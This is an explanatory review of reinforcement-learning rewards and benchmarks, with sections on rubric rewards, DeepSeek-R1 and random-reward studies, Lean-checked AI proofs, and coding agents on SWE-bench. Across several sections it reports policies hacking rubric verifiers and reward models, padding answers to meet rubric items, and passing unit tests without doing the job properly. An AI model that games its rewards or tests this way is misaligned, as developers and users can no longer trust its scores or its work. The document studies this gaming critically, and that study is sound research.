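The best version scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench than a model trained on an AI judge's overall ratings without a rubric. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the results, so only the test items were independent of the training. The improvement of up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, is better evidence that some of the improvement carried over, because those questions have known answers.

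### Verifier error

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how far a policy can exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. Three of them had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. The team compared GPT-4o-mini with a stronger verifier, gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge in the experiments where policies learned to deceive AI judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model four times, using each verifier once on medical questions and once on science questions. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no part in the training, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

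Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items the verifier had newly ticked since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The share could rise just because the policy was running out of genuine improvements, so chance errors made up more of the new ticks. But there is also a problem in the total scores. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept climbing, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The HealthBench score peaked earlier. It rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. With gpt-oss-120b, the HealthBench score reached 31.9 and stayed close to that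 level.

These results only partly support the carry-over claim. Training with the weak verifier improved the answers, even by the panel's stricter reading of the rubric, but the later gains appeared only in GPT-4o-mini's scores.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited items, and sorted the explanations into three groups of roughly equal size. The verifier had accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or matched the general topic instead of the exact point. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions. The panel may therefore make some of these mistakes too, and the method can't count an error that the panel shares with the verifier.

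The researchers also measured how closely the models agreed with human experts on a separate set of medical answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. So when the panel rejects one of gpt-oss-120b's ticks, it is less clear which is right.

Most developers can't afford to run three leading models at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes answers y with the rubric C in view, and the developer calculates how much less likely it would have been to write them from the question x alone:

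Δ = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, C)] per token

A token is a word or part of a word. As the policy learns to write answers that meet the rubrics without seeing them, Δ rises towards zero. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer can use Δ to detect when the policy has stopped learning to meet the rubrics, but not to judge whether the rubrics contain the right criteria.

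### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The researchers had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the untrained model's answers on 500 questions. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

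| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is evidence against the framing claim. The panel agreed that the trained model met the rubric better, so mistakes by the training verifier can't explain why the judges otherwise liked its answers less.

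About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Less than 9 percent rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it might go wrong. During training, the share of "include" items that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of "avoid" items fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The answers nearly tripled in length. Answers that met more "include" items tended to make more false claims, mainly because they made more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed with the rubric score.

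The size of the reversal depends partly on how the researchers set up the comparison. When they had judges assess answers without the rubric, they told them to rate conciseness and to mark down an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong". Those instructions are themselves a short rubric, and they penalise exactly the habit the trained model had acquired.

The same model did less badly on HealthBench's questions. Without a rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model on about 57 percent of the questions where both kinds of judging produced a winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder results to HealthBench's better-balanced items, 22.5 percent of which, by weight, concern things to avoid. But that can't explain the preferences without a rubric, because the judges didn't see those items and the model hadn't trained on them. A likelier reason is that the answers grew less,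 to 1.7 times their original length.

Rubric-based grades are sometimes a better guide than those of an AI judge without a rubric. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports that rubric-based grades correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary AI judge, though only two physicians took part. A rubric may well be the better measure for ordinary answers but become the worse one after a model has trained on it.

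No physician judged the trained model's answers in this study. Each setting had a single training run, so the results may partly reflect chance. The policies were also small. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in verifier error with GPT-4o-mini, but the researchers did not use them to test for faults in the rubric.

Rubrics written by physicians have gaps too. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) added one medical error to each of a set of answers, changed nothing else, and graded the answers again. Scores on HealthBench and two other benchmarks often stayed the same, in one example even when the error was a hundredfold overdose. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in 80 percent of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Like the rubrics used in training, HealthBench can miss dangerous mistakes,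 so a higher score on it is weak evidence that a model makes fewer of them.

### Adding up the items

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal, with three training runs per setting, and traced part of it to the way the reward adds up the rubric items. The researchers graded a 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench in two ways. One used the rubric items for each question, as published results usually do. The other used general criteria, also written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, so any difference between the two scores must come from the criteria. A different model checked the rubric items during training.

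| Training reward | Question-specific items | Physicians' general criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Items added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Items added up, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the model trained on added-up rubric items wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both general criteria for the case. One criterion was that the response should not bury the referral in verbose text.

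The proposed repair puts related items into a few groups, and a group earns its points only if the answer meets every item in it. In the head injury example, the first two items could form one group and the last two another. The short answer would keep its 6 points out of 11, while the long one would drop from 7 to 5. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote these groups and graded the results, which could have biased the results in the groups' favour. But when another model wrote the groups, the score on the general criteria changed by less than two points.

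Grouping the same items recovered about a third of the loss, so missing items can't explain all of it. But the best versions still scored 17 points below the untrained model on the general criteria. The researchers attribute this gap to group scores still being added together, which lets a policy make up for failing one group by doing well on another. The untrained model is also an imperfect standard, because its cautious answers met few of the question-specific items.

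Judges without a rubric disagreed about whether the trained models were better, though either judge alone would have given a clear result. With ties and inconsistent verdicts excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the one trained with rewritten groups in 33 percent of medical comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80 percent. In science they disagreed even about the model trained on added-up items. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to it in 1 percent of comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 90 percent.

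### Where rubric training helped

The best evidence for rubrics comes from research planning. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), the researchers used models to extract research goals and rubrics from published papers, then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write plans for reaching those goals. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared its plans with the untrained model's for 100 goals, with three experts judging each goal. They preferred the trained model's plans 70 percent of the time and gave them an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's.

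The experts had no part in the reward, so this gain did carry over to human judgement. It also supports the framing claim for this task, because the experts rated how useful a plan would be as well as whether it met the rubric. They considered 84 percent of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. However, nobody carried out the plans, and only AI judges assessed the similar models trained on medical research.

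Goel and colleagues built in several safeguards. The verifier, a frozen copy of the untrained model, gave credit for an item only if the relevant part of the plan also followed all seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. Plans longer than 750 words lost points. The researchers also had a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, score the plans during training. Its scores stopped improving after about 120 steps while the verifier's kept rising, so they used the version of the trained model from step 100. Even so, the experts preferred the trained model's plans only 44 percent of the time for clarity and 36 percent for feasibility. Claude's ratings had already shown the plans becoming less cost-effective during training, but the verifier's had not.

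Other gains are smaller or less certain. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on added-up scores from science rubrics raised GPQA-Diamond scores from 41.1 to 44.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 42.9 to 49.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model, though results on this short test varied a lot between runs. Medical training didn't improve scores on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test. In writing, both judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model, and the researchers don't know why writing didn't show the same decline. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports gains of about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, as scored by a judge that used no rubric and had no part in the reward.

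Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. In an instruction-following experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), which used items curated by experts, answers became 33 percent shorter as the rubric score rose. But the answers were judged by the same kind of rubric used in training, so the experiment doesn't show that the shorter answers were better.

### Repairing the verifier and the rubric

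Some repairs deal with the verifier. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used several judges during training, gave more weight to confident ones and left out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. This method beat each judge used alone on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond, while a simple average of the judges did not beat the best one. The method doesn't help with mistakes that the judges share. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a verifier so that researchers can see when a policy begins to exploit them.

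*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces simple addition of rubric items with the kind of statistical model used for exams, which estimates how difficult each item is and how well it separates good answers from bad. This raised the score by 1.7 points, but that score also came from rubric items.

Farrow and colleagues tried to fill gaps in the rubrics by adding items aimed at known kinds of error and by checking claims against retrieved sources. Both methods caught some of the planted mistakes that the original rubrics had missed, but they also produced objections to the unaltered answers. The added items work only for errors that someone has anticipated.

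Another approach is to revise the rubric as the policy changes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model reads the policy's latest answers at each training step, writes refined items and discards any that don't distinguish between those answers. If the policy starts padding its answers, a new item can penalise the padding, provided the model writing the items recognises it as a fault. Revision also makes the training score harder to interpret, since 0.7 on one version of the rubric may represent better or worse answers than 0.7 on another. Developers therefore still need a fixed test.

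## Mathematical reasoning: from benchmark answers to new proofs

Most mathematics competition questions have one correct answer, usually a number, so a short program can check a model's answer without a rubric. Padding and flattery don't raise the score. Developers used this kind of check to train the reasoning models of 2025, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and then used it again to judge those models on benchmarks. It was therefore unclear how much better the models had become at mathematics. Proofs of open problems removed most of that doubt in 2026.

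### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without first copying worked solutions. DeepSeek started from a language model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to continue text from web pages and e-books. R1-Zero had to write its reasoning and its final answer between separate markers. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and proper use of the markers, and did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek checked each answer against a stored one or, for programming questions, with a set of tests.

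The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers with one another. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and each gets the score

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

where r is that answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. Suppose all 16 use the markers properly and four are correct. Each correct answer then gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. A drift penalty holds the model back, as in RLHF, and so does a rule called clipping, which stops an update from gaining anything by moving the probability of a word outside a set range.

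DeepSeek used no reward model for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies hack reward models in long training runs.

R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of questions from an American high school math competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, well above the average human competitor. The first version of the R1-Zero paper gave 71.0 percent, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which is why both figures circulate. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7 percent. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work without being told to.

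The reward and the benchmark used the same kind of check on different questions. This is much less worrying here than with an AI judge, because a program that compares two numbers rarely makes mistakes that could affect both. However, the AIME 2024 questions were public before DeepSeek released the underlying model in December 2024, so the model could have been trained on them. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning was correct. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, and would earn the full reward even though the method is invalid.

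The reward also left out readability. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. The added reward slightly reduced performance, but people found the reasoning easier to read.

In its last stage of training, R1 also learned from reward models for general requests. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on comparisons from one of its earlier models, which judged pairs of answers using Arena-Hard's prompt format. DeepSeek then evaluated R1 on Arena-Hard, among other benchmarks.

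| Benchmark | Grading | Before the last stage | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Answer match | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | Answer match | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | AI judge | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | AI judge | 75.6 | 92.3 |

DeepSeek explains that most of the training in mathematics happened in earlier stages, which is plausible. But I would not read the bottom two rows as evidence of a much larger improvement than the top two, since the helpfulness reward came from a close imitation of the test. DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

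### The doubts of 2025

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) reports that even rewarding incorrect answers could work for models like this one.

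The random rewards, which served as a placebo, produced almost three quarters of the effect. A researcher who tried a new reward on this model and saw a 20-point gain on MATH-500 would have learned nothing about the reward. However, two other model families, Llama and OLMo 2, improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

It is surprising that random rewards have any effect, since they encourage and discourage each answer equally often. Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to clipping, which they said amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code.

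*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offered a simpler explanation, which is that Qwen had probably seen many of the test questions before. Given the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, while a Llama model of similar size completed 3.8 percent. A model can hardly guess the exact ending of a question it has never seen. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's developers had acknowledged possible contamination, because the training and validation questions in the underlying dataset are so similar.

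Contamination may not fully explain why random rewards improve scores. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third position, that clipping has too small an effect to matter and that strong models of other families also gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 with coin-toss rewards on "questions" made of random fragments of text. The model's final accuracy depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the fragments. The researchers suggest that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour that a model already has, and that some of the random updates reinforce it. The dispute is still open, but all sides can accept that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

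A separate doubt was whether even correct rewards taught models anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examined this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In a made-up example, a model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of ten problems before reinforcement learning. Training raises the chance to 90 percent on seven problems and lowers it to zero on the other three. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5 to 63 percent, but with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model solves nearly all ten and the trained model only seven.

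The paper found this pattern in several model families and in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Reward-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many, and the base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Training a base model on a stronger model's solutions could teach it ones that it couldn't produce before. DeepSeek's results fit that last finding. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024 after training on a stronger model's outputs, compared with 47.0 percent when it was trained with reinforcement learning instead.

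Someone who asks a question only once will still prefer the trained model, because the jump from 5 to 63 percent is a real improvement for them. Large values of k also overstate the untrained model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so several hundred attempts give the model many chances to reach the right number through bad reasoning, and answer matching would count that as a solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the problems come in a suitable order.

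### From answers to olympiad proofs

*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) was a fair test of the reasoning that answer matching leaves out. It gave 11 of the best reasoning models the problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs, and graded what they wrote. Models that had done impressively on contests like AIME were severely limited in writing rigorous proofs, so their ability to find answers seemed to carry over poorly to proofs.

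AI systems' performance in mathematics soon improved. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* gives their scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the maximum is 42. In 2024, two specialised programs from Google DeepMind scored 28, enough for a silver medal. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think, which wrote its proofs in ordinary language, scored 35, enough for gold. The competition's coordinators graded it, while three former medallists gave an OpenAI model the same score. In 2026, several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 42.

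The problems were new each year, and in 2025 human graders read every step, so their grading was far less likely to have the same faults as answer matching. This is good evidence that the models had become better at mathematical argument. It is weaker evidence that training with answer matching caused the improvement, since the companies may have used other rewards as well.

A proof of an open problem is about as independent of past training data as a test can be, because there is no known solution that a model could memorise or a developer could reward it for matching. An olympiad problem is less independent because it has a known solution, and somebody may have published a similar one.

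A solution is new only if the problem was open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to a press report reposted on SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, replied that "open" on the site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that he had missed.

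Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the main conjecture about this question (OpenAI, 2026). This time there was no misunderstanding. Nine outside mathematicians checked the construction and wrote it up, and another then improved the result. One expert told The Decoder that many number theorists would now look closely at other open problems in geometry.

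Checking by hand worked for one result, but on 6 October OpenAI published a large collection of them, announced in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The commentary *New Math from OpenAI* counts 722 manuscripts, which came from attempts at about 4,000 problems. Nobody could referee that many papers quickly, and their style would not show which were right. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that bad mathematics used to be recognisable by its bad writing, but that AI proofs, right or wrong, "will always look convincing".

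### The local smoothing conjecture

Three weeks later OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. A wave that starts out spread around a sphere can converge on the centre, where it briefly becomes far more concentrated. Sogge conjectured, roughly, that such strong focusing cannot last, so a wave's average concentration over a period of time is much lower than its peak.

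Xiangyu Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, gives the exact statement. The size of a wave f is its Lᵖ norm,

‖f‖ₚ = (∫ |f(x)|ᵖ dx)^(1/p)

in which a larger p gives more weight to the peaks. In n dimensions, a wave of frequency R can grow by a factor of about

R^((n − 1)(1/2 − 1/p))

by a given later moment. The conjecture says that averaging over time removes almost R^(1/p) of this growth whenever p is at least 2n/(n − 1). In three dimensions this critical value of p is 3, where the growth at the worst moment is R^(1/3) and averaging should remove nearly all of it. OpenAI's proof limits what remains to about (log R)^(2/3). If the frequency goes up from a thousand to a million, the factor for the worst moment rises from 10 to 100, while the limit on the average rises only from 3.6 to 5.8, constants aside.

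Mathematicians had been approaching the critical value for years. In three dimensions, a well-known theorem gave the conjectured gain for p of 4 or more, and later work lowered that bound to 10/3. Guth, Hong Wang and Zhang had settled the two-dimensional case, and the new proof covers every dimension.

It also works differently. Many earlier arguments go from one scale to the next through a chain of inequalities, and each inequality can lose information about how waves cancel each other. OpenAI's proof runs as follows:

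1. It adds extra variables to space and time and builds from the wave a quantity that is conserved in all of them together. One entry of this quantity is the square of a filtered version of the wave. The squaring comes after the waves are added up, so the entry keeps track of their interference.
2. It solves an auxiliary equation of the Monge–Ampère type, which prescribes a determinant of second derivatives. The solution yields an energy that contains the squared wave to the power n/(n − 1). That is the wave itself to the power 2n/(n − 1), the critical value.
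3. It shows that this energy cannot be much greater between times 1 and 2 than it was at time 0.

Xiangyu Wang suggests that the method may succeed because it handles interference more precisely. Wang's exposition also traces several ingredients to earlier mathematicians, and one of the closest precedents is an inequality by Serre in a quite different setting. So the model used known ideas, as mathematicians do, but it could not have recalled the proof because no proof existed yet.

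The result settles other famous problems, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space thin tubes can fill if they point in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case in 2025, which a colleague called a "once-in-a-century kind of result", according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025). Local smoothing implies the conjecture in all dimensions. Xiangyu Wang's *Restriction estimates using multilinear Kakeya* (2026), on a related problem, presents exponents that had been the best known in several dimensions and states that OpenAI's manuscript supersedes them.

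The proof can be checked in the programming language Lean as well as by specialists. OpenAI's model produced it on 18 October and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the company's statement.

### What Lean certifies

In Lean, people write definitions, theorems and proofs as computer code. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the code first defines a number as even if it equals 2m for some whole number m. The proof must take two even numbers, 2m and 2k, supply the whole number m + k, and justify each step that turns 2m + 2k into 2(m + k). A small program called the kernel checks every step against the basic axioms of logic. A finished proof must not add extra axioms or contain the keyword "sorry", which lets an author leave a gap.

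The kernel could have a bug, and a search through enough proofs might find it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have guarded against this by writing versions of the kernel in several languages. A bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. AI judges from different companies offer much less protection, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

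Lean can check very long proofs. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, in a proof of about 17 million lines of code. No person will ever read all of it, but the organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the result.

A checker like this changes the result of the calculation about the best of 16 answers. The reward has practically no error, so picking the highest-scoring answer doesn't favor answers that scored too high by luck. A model can try 4,000 problems, or a million proofs of one problem, and anything Lean accepts is still a proof. The same search with an AI judge would turn up the most persuasive false proofs. The three manuscripts OpenAI has withdrawn from its October collection all came from the group without Lean proofs, which is a small piece of evidence for this difference.

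When the goal is to prove a given statement, a reward from Lean matches that goal very closely, and using Lean to evaluate the system as well does no harm. Go is the only other case so far where this was true.

Lean checks a proof of the statement as written in code, but a person has to make sure that this is the intended statement. According to Fermat's last theorem, for example, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone forgot to write "positive", Lean could accept a disproof, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A famous conjecture usually takes only a few lines to state, so experts can check it, though they must also check the definitions it relies on.

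Lean doesn't certify the paper that accompanies a proof either. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the movement of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that the speed they predict becomes infinite. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the paper accompanying that proof with the Lean code. One estimate requires four extra derivatives of the input in the paper and five in the code. For another, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

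In their simplest example of this, they gave a chatbot a true claim about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a wrong proof, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked the chatbot to translate the proof into Lean. It used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

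Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the Navier–Stokes paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They also argue that faithful translation of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That argument is about all possible texts, so a mathematician can still read one theorem in Lean and see that it is the right one. The mismatch matters mostly to people who want to learn from the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

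### What a correct proof leaves out

A policy rewarded for the number of theorems that Lean accepts could earn reward indefinitely by proving trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3. OpenAI's results avoid this because mathematicians, rather than Lean, had judged the problems important and chosen them, in many cases decades ago.

Tao goes further and doubts that solving problems was ever the goal. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes an October 2026 lecture in which he called it a means to broader ends and said that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms mathematics. He objects to treating problem-solving as the goal, which doesn't make the proofs any less valid. His claim about harm is partly a prediction, and nobody has yet measured the harm.

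One of those ends is understanding. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had left a problem about quantum games open in 2016 and always meant to return to it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that OpenAI's solution is correct because there is a Lean version, but says it will take him some time to digest. He found the document describing the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". OpenAI seems to accept the point. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says that OpenAI has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

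Whether this is a serious loss depends on who wants the proof. An engineer who needs to know that a program can't crash may be content with the certificate. A mathematician usually reads a proof for ideas to use elsewhere, so a theorem with an unreadable proof is worth much less to them. Until recently this difference hardly mattered, because people who could prove a hard theorem could nearly always explain it. A correct proof was therefore a good proxy for understanding, but it is not a reliable one when AI writes the proof.

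STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools let people produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee also worried about volume. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, and STOC lists 1,665 for 2027, even though authors may now submit at most five papers each. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.

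One of STOC's new rules requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the paper's main ideas and the difficulties in proving them. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so a paper could be rejected even if Lean has accepted its proof. A fluent speaker might well do better than a shy one who understands more. The committee describes the policies as experiments.

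## Coding agents: passing tests and doing the job

A program can check code, but much less thoroughly than it can check a proof. Programmers write unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A unit test covers only the inputs its writer thought of, whereas a Lean proof about whole numbers covers all of them. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and its tests try 2 and 5, then 1 and 9. A function that always returns the second number passes both tests.

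Coding agents are language models that can read and edit a project's files and run commands. Developers have mostly judged them by benchmarks made of unit tests, and such tests also serve as rewards in training. Users want a change that works, breaks nothing else and leaves the code easy to maintain, and passing the tests is a proxy for that.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

The best-known of these benchmarks, SWE-bench, came out in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects whose code and history are public on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, often a bug report, that a programmer resolved with a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own patch, or set of edits.

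OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the patch is then run against two sets of tests, which the agent never sees. One set failed on the old code and passed after the programmer's fix, so it checks the repair. The other passed both before and after the fix, so it checks that nothing else has broken. The patch counts only if it passes every test in both sets.

Programmers wrote these tests to check their own solutions, so the tests can reject other valid ones. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue is that a function ignores one of its options. The test passes only if the code gives a warning with the exact wording the programmers chose in a discussion that the agent can't read.

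OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers assigned to each. It discarded the 68 percent in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing unfair tasks accounted for at least part of the gain.

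Unit tests are as convenient for rewarding a model in training as they are for evaluating it. DeepSeek used them to reward R1-Zero's answers to programming questions. SWE-bench also scores answers with unit tests, but its tasks are different and usually much larger. Developers who want to train on tasks in SWE-bench's format can make them from any open-source project with a history of tested fixes.

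Developers of closed models disclose less. OpenAI's posts on SWE-bench describe the grader in detail but not the rewards used to train its own coding models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with driving the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check solutions. The rewards and the grader therefore very likely overlap to some extent, but outsiders can't tell how much.

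### What maintainers would accept

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. For a study published in March 2026, it recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub much as usual, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch, and either accepted it or asked for changes.

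Careful reviewers can disagree about a patch, so some rejections reflect the reviewer more than the code. To estimate how many, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68 percent of them. METR then divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. METR left the test scores unadjusted because the human patches pass all the tests.

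On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 points below the benchmark score, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points below. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on just under 58 percent of tasks, while the maintainers would have accepted their patches on about 23 percent, or just over 33 percent after the adjustment. Reading the benchmark score as the share of issues an agent could resolve unaided would have been far too optimistic.

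The adjustment is sensible but rough. It is based on 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include that uncertainty. If the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human patches were 55 percent, about the lowest plausible figure for a sample of this size, the gap would shrink to about 16 points. At 81 percent, it would grow to about 30. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too wide. On the other hand, METR told them to overlook the lack of new tests in a patch, which favoured the agents.

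The maintainers rejected some patches mainly because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't properly fix the issue. Better tests would catch a patch that passes without fixing the bug, but no test of what the code does will catch a working patch that is hard to read. Training an agent only to pass tests therefore doesn't reward it for writing code that people can maintain.

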